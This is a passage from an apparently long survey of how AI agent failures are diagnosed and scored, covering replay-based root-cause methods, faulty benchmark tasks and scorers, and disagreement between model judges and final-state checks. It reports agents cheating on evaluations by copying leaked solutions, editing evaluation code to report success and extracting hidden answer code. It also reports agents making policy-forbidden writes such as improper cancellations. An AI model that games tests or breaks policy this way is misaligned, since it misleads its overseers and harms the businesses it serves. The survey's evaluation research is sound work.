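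A live shop would be harder to replay than a folder of code, because repeating step 5 would pay the customer again, and the stock or the policy may have changed since the first run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which describes a similar method, uses simulated tools in place of real ones that have side effects.

### Success without the correction

An agent may succeed after a correction only because it got another try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure how often this happens. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, with refunds, cancellations and stock changes. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The benchmark restores the state before that step and lets the original agent continue five times after the replacement. It also restarts the agent five times after its own original action. The score is

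causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The success rate can be high even without a correction. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. If we didn't subtract this rate from the success rate with a correction, these successes would count as evidence for any correction, even an irrelevant one.

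In a test of 13 models on 62 failed runs, Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 percentage points, but no two models differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five after the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised successes from none to three. Another changed a refund at step 42, which lowered successes from three to none. So corrections at different steps can each repair a run, and a plausible correction can make it worse. However, five continuations give only a rough estimate for a single run.

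Restarting can also mislead about which step matters. Shah restarts the agent just before each step, so that it chooses that step and all later ones again. For the refund curve, the success rates would be 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.10. Step 1 appears to matter as much as any other only because a restart there also gives the agent another try at step 3. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a restart still has a statistically reliable effect. That choice depends on the number of continuations run from each step. With 20, a success rate of 0.10 may be indistinguishable from zero, which would make step 3 the choice. With 100, the rate is clearly above zero, so the choice is step 5.

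A failure can also require two mistakes together. For example, the agent might misread the price and then ignore a preview that shows the right one. Correcting either mistake would prevent the failure, so testing them separately gives each full responsibility. Shah divides the responsibility with Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every possible order of adding the steps. Here each mistake gets half. On an artificial problem with two joint causes and one irrelevant step, the method gave shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which is close to the known answer. Shah has not tested the method's accuracy on failures of real agents.

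### AgenTracer's corrected and corrupted runs

Rerunning every suspicious failure takes a lot of compute, but reruns can also produce training data for a model that reads logs. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them this way for multi-agent systems. For each failed run, the model DeepSeek-R1 proposed a corrected action for the first step, and the system continued from there. DeepSeek-R1 could see the right answer but was told not to reveal it. If the system still failed, DeepSeek-R1 tried the next step, and so on. The first step whose correction led to success was labeled as the cause of the failure.

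Zhang and colleagues also did the reverse with successful runs, corrupting one step and continuing from there. If the run then failed, they labelled the corrupted step as the cause. The two methods together gave them more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a fairly small model, AgenTracer-8B.

On Who&When, the dataset of failed runs labelled by experts, AgenTracer-8B found the exact step in 20.7% of the hand-built system's runs and 37.3% of the automatically generated systems' runs, without seeing the right answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from 2025, did roughly as well, with 19.0% and 38.8%, but both models usually missed the labelled step. AgenTracer-8B's explanations may still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues gave them to other agent systems for another attempt, performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2%.

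ReplayRCA's comparison would reveal a weakness in the labels from failed runs. AgenTracer's published procedure runs one continuation per correction and stops at the first success. Suppose the system would succeed 25% of the time after any restart, even with a useless correction. The chance of at least one success in the first three steps is then 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, so many labels could point to early steps that contained no mistake. Corrupted runs have a similar problem, because a system that often fails may fail for reasons unrelated to the corruption. *REFLECT* starts with a suspected step, tests it by replaying the run with a specific correction, and uses the result to revise its diagnosis.

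### DiagEval: a bad test or bad software?

In some evaluations, an agent tests software. For example, a developer may have it click through a new website to check whether the features work. If the agent can't find the upvote button, the website may lack one, or the agent may not have scrolled far enough. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiagEval* that one failed attempt isn't enough to tell which is the case. A feature works if at least one valid path leads to it, and a failed attempt rules out only the path the agent took.

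After a failure, DiagEval picks a point in the run from which to try again and has a language model guess what went wrong. It then tries new branches from that point:

- If the agent may have clicked the wrong thing, it tries another route to the same goal.
- If the agent may not have seen everything, it scrolls, opens menus or visits other pages.
- If the website may have been briefly unstable, it repeats the action.

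A verified success on any branch ends the diagnosis, and DiagEval passes the software. Failures raise a score p for "the software is defective", which starts at 0.5:

new p = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × γ)

The value of γ is 0.6 for another route, 0.5 for a wider search and 0.4 for a repeat, so a failed repeat counts most against the software. DiagEval stops and reports a defect once p reaches 0.7. One failed alternative route raises p to 0.625, and a failed wider search after that raises it to 0.77. A single failed repeat raises p to 0.71 on its own, so an agent that makes the same mistake twice could get working software rejected. Hong and colleagues set these values by hand and don't claim that p is a true probability.

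They tested DiagEval on two sets of web development tasks, with up to two rounds of diagnosis:

| | WebDevJudge-Unit (502 cases) | RealDevBench (429 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 69.9% → 78.3% | 65.0% → 81.6% |
| Working features wrongly failed | 114 → 46 | 132 → 50 |
| Defects correctly failed | 186 → 160 | 73 → 62 |
| Wrong failures fixed by DiagEval | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| Wrong failures fixed by two plain reruns | 28.1% | 46.2% |

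The targeted branches did much better than plain reruns, which often repeated the original mistake. But they also turned correct fail verdicts into passes, 26 on the first benchmark and 11 on the second. One real success is enough to prove that a feature works, but the agent can mistake a failure for a success, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Evaluators who care most about catching defects might therefore prefer to review new passes by hand.

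### Where logs are enough

Some faults can be found without a rerun. If an agent opens a file that its permissions forbid, or sends a refund call with no order number, the fault is in the log, and constraint checks like those of Barke and colleagues can find it directly. Rerunning the agent might even miss such faults. When the agent paid for the lamp before reading the policy, the customer still got the right amount, so a prefix value based on the final database may not fall at the step that broke the rule.

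Logs are less useful for mistakes that leave no immediate trace. Wang and colleagues' log-reading method found 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of coding runs, but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. An early error is often a bad plan, and the method tended to flag the later step where the agent acted on the plan.

Many logs can give more information than one. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) repeats a task and looks for agents and actions linked to failure, a method borrowed from software debugging. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty steps. Neither method requires the evaluator to restore the agent's state from the middle of a run.

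*Error Trace Regression* measures how unusual each step is compared with successful runs, then uses that number and the step's position to estimate the chance that the run is heading for failure. On three agent benchmarks, it found 81% of the root-cause steps, while a baseline that used the probabilities of the model's own text found 47%. These figures measure sensitivity, which doesn't count the other steps a method wrongly flags. The paper proves that its estimates converge as the number of logs grows, but this doesn't show that an unusual step caused the failure. In the AgentLens data, about half of the passing runs also followed an unusual path.

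An evaluator who treats such a pattern as causal must assume that the compared runs differ in no other way that affects the outcome. Suppose an agent handles 100 difficult refunds and 100 simple ones, and fails half of the difficult ones and a tenth of the simple ones. Rereading the policy makes no difference, but the agent does it in 60 difficult cases and only 10 simple ones. Of the 70 runs with a second reading, 31 fail (44%), compared with 29 of the other 130 (22%). Rereading therefore appears to double the failure rate, and a larger set of logs would make this false pattern look more certain.

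*SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing only runs that reach the same state and then take different actions. It measures how much the action reveals about the final state. Suppose the agent applies the mattress fee in four of eight runs. If those four runs all end with a 50-dollar refund and the other four all end with a 60-dollar refund, the score is one bit. If both choices lead to the same final state, the score is zero. Because the score uses final states instead of success, it can find important decisions even on a task that the agent always fails, where every prefix value is 0.

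They used the score to choose which decisions to show a stronger model, which then wrote advice for the agent. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of benchmark and model, by 11.7 points on average. The method still assumes that two states with the same description really are the same. If the description omits a customer's voucher, for example, the voucher could influence both the agent's choice and the result. The logs must also contain both choices, since nobody can compare the fee with an alternative the agent never tried.

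### How likely was the mistake to be necessary?

Even a perfect experiment gives average results, but a developer may want to know whether a mistake caused one particular failure. The probability of necessity, or PN, expresses this as a number. Let X = 1 mean that the agent applied the mattress fee, and Y = 1 mean that the refund failed. Then

PN = P(Y would be 0 if X were 0 | X = 1 and Y = 1)

A run that contained a mistake and failed might have succeeded without the mistake. Data can limit the chance of this to a range without fixing its exact value (Tian and Pearl, 2013, *Probabilities of Causation*).

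In the refund example, the agent fails 90% of the time after misreading the policy and 30% of the time after reading it correctly. Imagine 100 runs in which both outcomes are settled in advance but we can see only one. With the misreading, 90 fail, and without it, 30 fail. If all 30 are among the 90, then 60 of the 90 failures need the misreading, and PN is 67%. The overlap could be smaller, but at least 90 + 30 − 100 = 20 runs must fail either way. In that case, 70 of the 90 failures need the misreading, and PN is 78%. In general, if f₁ is the failure rate with the mistake and f₀ the rate without it,

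max(0, (f₁ − f₀) ÷ f₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − f₀) ÷ f₁)

This requires that nothing else influence both the mistake and the outcome. An evaluator can ensure that by restarting the agent from the same point and imposing each reading. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) also gives bounds for the chance that a factor is both necessary and sufficient. Running more continuations makes f₁ and f₀ more precise, but the range from 67% to 78% remains because no run can show its outcome under both readings. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that knowing part of the causal structure can narrow the range.

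One further assumption, called monotonicity, gives an exact answer. If misreading the policy never makes a refund succeed that would otherwise have failed, then all 30 failures are among the 90, and PN is exactly 67%. This assumption seems reasonable for the mattress fee, but it doesn't always hold for language models. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models wrong answers to the earlier parts of multi-part problems about images and video. On the reasoning tasks, 10 of the 12 did better with the wrong answers than with none. Hu and colleagues therefore don't assume monotonicity and report only the lower bound.

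## Failures that come from the task or the scorer

Rerunning an agent helps explain a failure only if the run really failed. Suppose the expected database for order 17 lists a $50 refund for the $60 lamp. Every correct refund then scores 0, whichever step the agent is rerun from. Such a run is a false fail, meaning it scores as a failure although the agent did the task. A false pass scores as a success although the agent did not do the task.

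As agents improve, false fails make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks have a wrong answer key that rejects every correct result. An agent that correctly completes half the tasks with right keys and half the tasks with wrong keys gets 550 failing scores, of which 50 (9%) are false. An agent that correctly completes 95% of each group gets 145 failing scores, of which 95 (66%) are false. A developer who reads the second agent's failed runs to learn its weaknesses will mostly find mistakes in the benchmark.

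### Tests that reject correct code

The audit that led OpenAI to stop using SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of its 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks may have faults too, but probably fewer, since o3 solved them reliably.

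In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In one task, the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy once fixed three problems in a single change. The task based on that change describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed only that one and failed.

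OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but has since withdrawn that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents that could run the tests then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

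Models can pass broken tasks. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10% must be both broken and passed. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. Leaked solutions may explain other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

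### The τ-bench airline tasks

Customer-service benchmarks have similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench for them, using runs by 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for two warning signs: tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often.

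From these logs they wrote a rubric for judging a failed run. If the agent broke the written policy or ignored what the customer asked for, the failure is the agent's. If it did neither, and the best explanation is a faulty answer key or an ambiguous instruction, the failure is the benchmark's. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks:

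| Kind of error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key cancels a basic economy booking that does not meet the conditions for cancellation |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They do not specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The answer key and the lookup tool give different dates of birth |

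Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 (success in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%. If both averages give each task equal weight, pass^5 on the faulty tasks was only about 1.6%.

Removing tasks that agents usually fail raises the average even if the tasks are sound, so the 40.0% depends on whether the researchers judged each task correctly. An independent review by a team at Amazon supports most of those judgments. It flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that the researchers removed, and the two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. The 40.0% also covers only the 25 remaining tasks, and these runs don't show how the agents would have done on corrected versions of the others.

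Even on sound tasks, agents with similar scores can have different weaknesses. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is instructed to push for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

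### Bugs in scorers and tools

Sometimes the scoring code is wrong even though the task is fine. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 post by METR, which evaluates frontier models, about a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. The bug led METR to underestimate the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, though Kirgis and colleagues don't specify whether that refers to success rate or another measure. They also report that CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, allowed too narrow a range for numerical answers and so underestimated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

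METR later revised its larger test suite, which includes HCAST tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. Faults were therefore common, but METR doesn't give a count for each reason, so it's unclear how many were scoring bugs.

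A small bug can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of the parser that extracted tool calls from models' responses. In a replay of 394 saved responses from Qwen3.6-27B, that version would have rejected 319 (81%). With the corrected parser, the same model made no mistakes in 298 steps.

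Scoring bugs can go unnoticed for a long time, because a deterministic scorer repeats the same error on every run and its results look stable. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a study of an agent that answers business questions from databases, lists six defects in its own scoring code. The researchers found four of them only after reporting results internally. The recurring defect was a denominator that counted the wrong set of cases. Because the researchers had kept the runs, they could rescore them after the later corrections and confirm that the task success rate had not changed.

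Other false fails come from the environment. Kirgis and colleagues report that in some evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks. These errors are not always the agent's fault. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the agent's default software lacked.

The agent's messages may not reveal such problems. In coding tasks, for example, the agent's patch can conflict with the changes the evaluator makes to install hidden tests. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) notes that this looks like an ordinary failure in the transcript, so its diagnostic system also reads the scorer's records, including which test stages never ran.

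### Passes that should not count

A model can pass a nearly impossible task if the answer has leaked. One SWE-bench Verified task, from the web framework Django, has tests that require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and in its recorded reasoning the model mentioned that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The code in such a run may be good, but the pass is poor evidence that the model can fix a bug it has not seen before.

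Agents can also find answers during the run. Kirgis and colleagues describe coding agents that read later versions of a project in its version history, and cybersecurity agents that found the exact answers in online write-ups. Others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

How an evaluator treats such runs can matter more than anything else about the evaluation. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR reports a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time:

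| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability that the run did not demonstrate. Leaving these runs out avoids both problems, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

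Runs in which the agent cheats may pass a test of the final result, so finding them also requires other checks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that language models, keyword searches and people all flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores.

An agent can also take a forbidden step and still leave the right final state, as in the refund run where it paid the refund before reading the policy. That run is a false pass only if the evaluator meant to test whether the agent follows the shop's procedure. Similarly, the lucky passes that AgentLens identified are not necessarily false passes, since a disorderly run can still end in a correct patch.

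Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and that an unexpected shortcut may not work there. They are replying to people who consider such a shortcut a real success because users care about results. For example, an agent that never reads the refund policy will get order 17 right and look reliable until someone asks for a refund after 31 days. Kirgis and colleagues also advise evaluators to count shortcuts separately in passing and failing runs. If nearly all of them occur in runs that fail anyway, they do little to inflate the score.

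*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that, on several benchmarks for agents that operate a computer or browser, the benchmarks' own scorers passed more than 20% of the runs that should have failed. But the paper used its own automated verifier to determine which runs should have failed, so some of these apparent false passes may be that verifier's errors.

### Separating agent faults from task defects

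Reading every failed run by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang sort failures on a software engineering benchmark into agent limitations and task defects, which include ambiguous descriptions, broken environments and tests that pass or fail unpredictably. Human annotators agreed closely on these labels, with a kappa of 0.929. Agreement on the decisive step in the TrajAudit study was lower, at 0.78. This suggests that people find it easier to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault than to name the decisive step, although the two studies used different runs.

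Their system, AutoTriage, gives the job to a model that can investigate. They tried three models, each with three levels of access: only the text of the run, read-only access to the files, or a full sandbox where the model could run code and the tests. GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox did best, with a kappa of 0.833, but the models did not all benefit equally from being able to run code.

Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often, producing plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the root cause. The models in the airline study erred in the same direction. Researchers had manually labelled 25 tasks as faulty. GPT-5 found 23 of them but also flagged 12 sound tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but flagged 9 sound ones. A team that removed every task these models flagged would throw out good tasks, and its agent's score would probably rise for the wrong reason.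 The opposite mistake, treating a faulty task as sound, also does harm. If a developer trains a model on failures and some of them are false, the training penalises correct behaviour.

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, distinguishes translation defects, scorer errors and agent failures. Fluent speakers reviewed a sample of its automatic labels and confirmed 84 of the 91 agent failures in it (92.3%). Agreement in Japanese was only 68%, because reviewers attributed several supposed agent failures to bad translations. The reviewers saw the automatic verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement, and they saw only selected evidence, not the full run.

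### How exact matching can decide a result in advance

In all these cases, someone could in principle fix the task or the scoring code. Exact matching can produce false fails even when the reference path is correct and the code has no bugs. Suppose the right tool turns a number x into 3x + 4, and the task is to start with 5 and apply the tool repeatedly. The reference path is 5, 19, 61, 187. An agent calls the wrong tool first and gets 11, then uses the right tool for the rest of the task:

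| Step | Reference path | The agent's run | Exact match | Relative to the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 → 19 | 5 → 11 (wrong tool) | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | 19 → 61 | 11 → 37 | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 61 → 187 | 37 → 115 | Fail | Pass |

The agent made one mistake, but exact matching marks all three steps wrong. The agent cannot get back to the expected values by working correctly from 11, because each correct step triples the gap, from 8 to 24 to 72. It would have to produce 19 or 61 itself, and it cannot calculate either number without knowing the tool's formula.

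Noorain and colleagues found this problem in their own experiment. They gave small and medium-sized open models tasks requiring one to eight tool calls. At each step, the model chose a tool based on whether the current number was odd or even, then passed that number to the tool. The tool multiplied it by one hidden constant, added another, and returned the remainder after a division. To measure the effect of earlier mistakes, they scored each model twice, once with a correct history and once with its own.

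They wanted to estimate two properties of the models. Severity is how much an earlier error harms later steps:

severity = 1 − P(step correct | earlier error) ÷ P(step correct | no earlier error)

A severity of 0 means the error does no further harm, and 1 means every later step fails. Recovery is the chance that a run returns to the path after leaving it.

Exact matching fixed both the severity and recovery scores in advance. None of the 869 steps taken after an error counted as correct, so severity was exactly 1. Recovery was 0 because none of the 580 off-path steps that had a next step led back to the path. A run could return only by hitting the right number by chance, with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 each time. Over 580 chances, that gives 0.0058 expected returns. A model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have produced the same scores as one that never did. This is a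 collision, and more runs of the same kind would not distinguish the two models.

The usual statistical checks did not reveal the problem, because they test whether the fitting procedure worked, not whether the data can answer the question. When Noorain and colleagues fitted a model of how errors spread, it estimated severity at 0.92 for one language model and 0.73 for another, and both intervals excluded the true value of 1. An earlier trial with simulated agents had also missed the problem. Those agents recovered by reading the correct answer directly, which a real model cannot do.

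Exact matching also affects the study's most striking figure. On tasks of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57.2% of steps right with a correct history and 17.9% with its own, a loss of 69%. It would be easy to conclude that mistakes badly confuse the model. But if every step after an error counts as wrong, then

loss at step t = 1 − (chance that all earlier steps were correct)

A model that is right 90% of the time at every step has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five steps without an error. Its loss at the sixth step is therefore 41%, even if it works just as well after an error as before. The 69% mostly reflects how often Llama had already made an error.

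Noorain and colleagues instead propose scoring each call relative to the current state. A call counts as correct if it properly continues from the value the model actually holds, as in the last column of the table. They could apply this rule to their saved responses without new model calls. Steps without an earlier error averaged 0.658 under both rules, as they should.

The new estimates of severity were 0.149 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.316 for ALLaM 2 7B. For a model that normally gets 60% of steps right, these would lower accuracy after an error to about 51% and 41%. The 89% intervals are wide, from 0.021 to 0.268 and from 0.066 to 0.503, but both exclude 0. So earlier errors seem to make these models worse at later steps, though the estimated effect is far smaller than with exact matching.

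The new rule takes more programming than storing one path, because someone has to work out the right continuation from every state an agent might reach. Different agents may also face different states, so their scores are harder to compare. And a high score no longer implies that the agent completed the task. In the example, the agent gets two of three steps right but ends with 115 instead of 187. Noorain and colleagues therefore report both measures and keep exact matching as the main one.

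It isn't clear how far the result extends beyond the paper's artificial tasks. The paper first describes the result as applying generally to scoring against a fixed path whose values the model cannot reconstruct, but later leaves open whether it depends on the hidden constants. In many real tasks, the agent can recover the right value. The agent that looked up order 71 by mistake could then look up order 17, because the customer's message still contained the number. An exact match would still fail that run because of the extra call, which an in-order match would allow.

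The estimates of 0.149 and 0.316 may not apply to stronger agents either. Both come from small models on tasks where a correct argument is a copy of the number from the previous step. ALLaM tended to choose the opposite of the tool that the odd-or-even rule required, so its figure may have little bearing on an agent that understands the task. Severity is undefined for Qwen3.6-27B, which made no mistakes while working from its own history and so had no steps after an error on which to measure the damage.

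## When different scorers give different results

Two scorers can give very different results for the same saved responses, as they did for the severity of Llama 3.1 8B's errors. Scores can also differ because someone revised the scorer between two evaluations, or because a benchmark uses different scorers for different tasks and averages the results. All of these can change a score or ranking even when the agent stays the same.

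### Reliability and validity

A scorer is reliable if it gives the same result each time it scores the same run. It is valid if it measures what the evaluator wants to know. A deterministic scorer is reliable in this sense, but it may still measure the wrong thing. For example, a scorer that searches the reply for "60" will give the same verdict on order 17 every time, whether or not the agent issued the refund it promised.

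Model judges can be almost as reliable and have the same problem. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgments. Two judges that companies use in production had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but also a severe position bias, meaning that they favoured an answer because of where it appeared. Repeating a question won't reveal this bias, because the bias pushes the verdict the same way each time.

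### Four scorers on the same 2,160 runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four scorers on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 tasks three times each under four sets of safeguards, which gives 2,160 runs. The scorers had access to different information:

- Final-state scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the required actions with a reference.
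- A model judge (GPT-4.1 mini) reads the conversation and the tool calls, without the policy or a reference answer.
- A second version of the judge also reads the policy.
- A write check compares whether the task calls for a write, meaning a change to the database, with whether a write occurred.

The write check is deterministic, and it also names the kind of failure:

| | Agent changed the database | Agent changed nothing |
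|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Expected write (pass) | Missing write (fail) |
| Task calls for no change | Forbidden write (fail) | Correct refusal (pass) |

Im called the judge twice on every run, and its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. But the judge agreed with final-state scoring on only 56.2% of runs. The write check agreed with final-state scoring on 76.1% of runs and with the judge on 78.2%.

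When the judge and final-state scoring disagreed, the judge was nearly always the one that passed the run. Final-state scoring failed 1,007 runs, and the judge passed 929 of them. The judge failed only 17 runs that final-state scoring passed.

Both agreement figures are less impressive than they look because the judge passed about 96% of all runs. A scorer that passed the same share at random would agree with final-state scoring 53% of the time, so 56.2% is barely better than chance. Similarly, two unrelated judges that each passed 95% of runs would agree on about 90% of them.

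### Comparing the scorers with people

To find out which scorers were right, two people independently labelled 120 of the runs. They saw the policy, the conversation and the changes to the database, but not the reference answers or any scorer's results. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs.

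The first three columns of figures show how often each scorer agreed with the human labels. The last two show its errors in judging whether the agent handled the request correctly, as shares of all runs.

| Scorer | Request | Policy | Decision to write | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
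| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Passing every run | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

The judge did little better than a rule that passes everything. Final-state scoring did much better. It produced more false fails than false passes, possibly because of flawed answer keys.

No scorer beat the pass-everything rule on policy, but the human labels are also least reliable there. The annotators first agreed on policy in 65.0% of runs. After meeting to clarify the criterion, they relabelled the runs for policy and agreed in 74.2%, with a kappa of only 0.306. Kappa was 0.686 for handling the request and 0.477 for the decision to write. The annotators discussed 62 of the 120 runs to settle their remaining disagreements.

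The annotators were Im and a colleague from the same company, so they were less independent than two outsiders would have been. The main results for the request and the decision to write still held when Im used only the labels both had agreed on beforehand. But the ranking of the scorers on policy changed, so these data can't show which scorer judges policy best.

### What the write check catches and misses

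Eleven of the labelled runs contained a forbidden write. In a typical case, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a booking that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Both versions of the judge passed all 11 runs, while final-state scoring and the write check failed all 11.

The write check's perfect result follows from how Im defined the runs to count. A run counted only if the reference called for no write, the log showed one, and the annotators judged the decision wrong, so every counted run fails the write check by definition. The judge missed all of these runs, which is the more informative result.

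A fairer test of the write check is the full set of 53 runs in which the annotators considered the decision to write wrong. The check caught 24 of them, the 11 forbidden writes and 13 missing writes, while final-state scoring caught 40. In 25 of the 29 runs that the write check missed, the agent made an expected write, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The check ignores what the agent wrote, so it would also pass a refund of 50 dollars on order 17. It raised few false alarms, failing 6 of the 67 runs in which the annotators approved of the decision.

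The check also requires knowing whether each task calls for a write. τ²-bench supplies this, but a real shop would have to work it out for every request. That is easier than specifying the whole final database. But if a refund depends on the delivery date, the product and the customer's history, somebody still has to apply most of the policy to decide whether it is due.

Stronger judges narrowed the gap. On the labelled runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes and agreed with people about the request 73.7% of the time. The write check agreed 76.6% of the time, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 points worse to 8 points better for the judge, so the judge may be the better scorer. Giving this judge the policy document made it stricter but not more accurate. It caught all 11 forbidden writes but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered entirely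 correct. All the judges came from one company and used one basic prompt, so other judges may do better.

The study also shows how the choice of scorer can hide a fault in a safeguard. Without safeguards, 11.1% of runs contained a forbidden write, and having another model check each write did not reduce this significantly. In one retail run, the checking model blocked a legitimate change to an order because it could not confirm the order's status. It received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status began at character 950. Final-state scoring failed the run, but the judge passed it. A team that used only the judge might have missed that its safeguard was blocking valid requests.

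### Earlier results from web agents

An earlier study, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), found similar errors in the scoring of web agents. Experts labelled 1,302 runs from five benchmarks, and the study tested 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rules against those labels. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes the rules gave, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts judged successful. For example, one rule required an exact match to "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that gave this correct answer.

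The judges were usually too lenient. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but about 30% of the runs it passed had failed. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Lù and colleagues also asked the experts about side effects and repeated actions, but the web tasks had no policy document. The τ²-bench study adds separate labels for policy and for decisions to change data.

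The errors were large enough to change the ranking of two agents on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

| Agent | Experts | Benchmark's rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead, while both automatic scorers put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The percentages fit a sample of 78 tasks, so Qwen2.5-VL led by only three tasks under the rules and two under the judge. Another set of runs could easily have changed the order.

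### How a ranking can reverse

Two scorers can rank agents differently even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose a shop tests two agents on 100 requests. The shop's policy allows a payment for 60 of them and requires a refusal for the other 40.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
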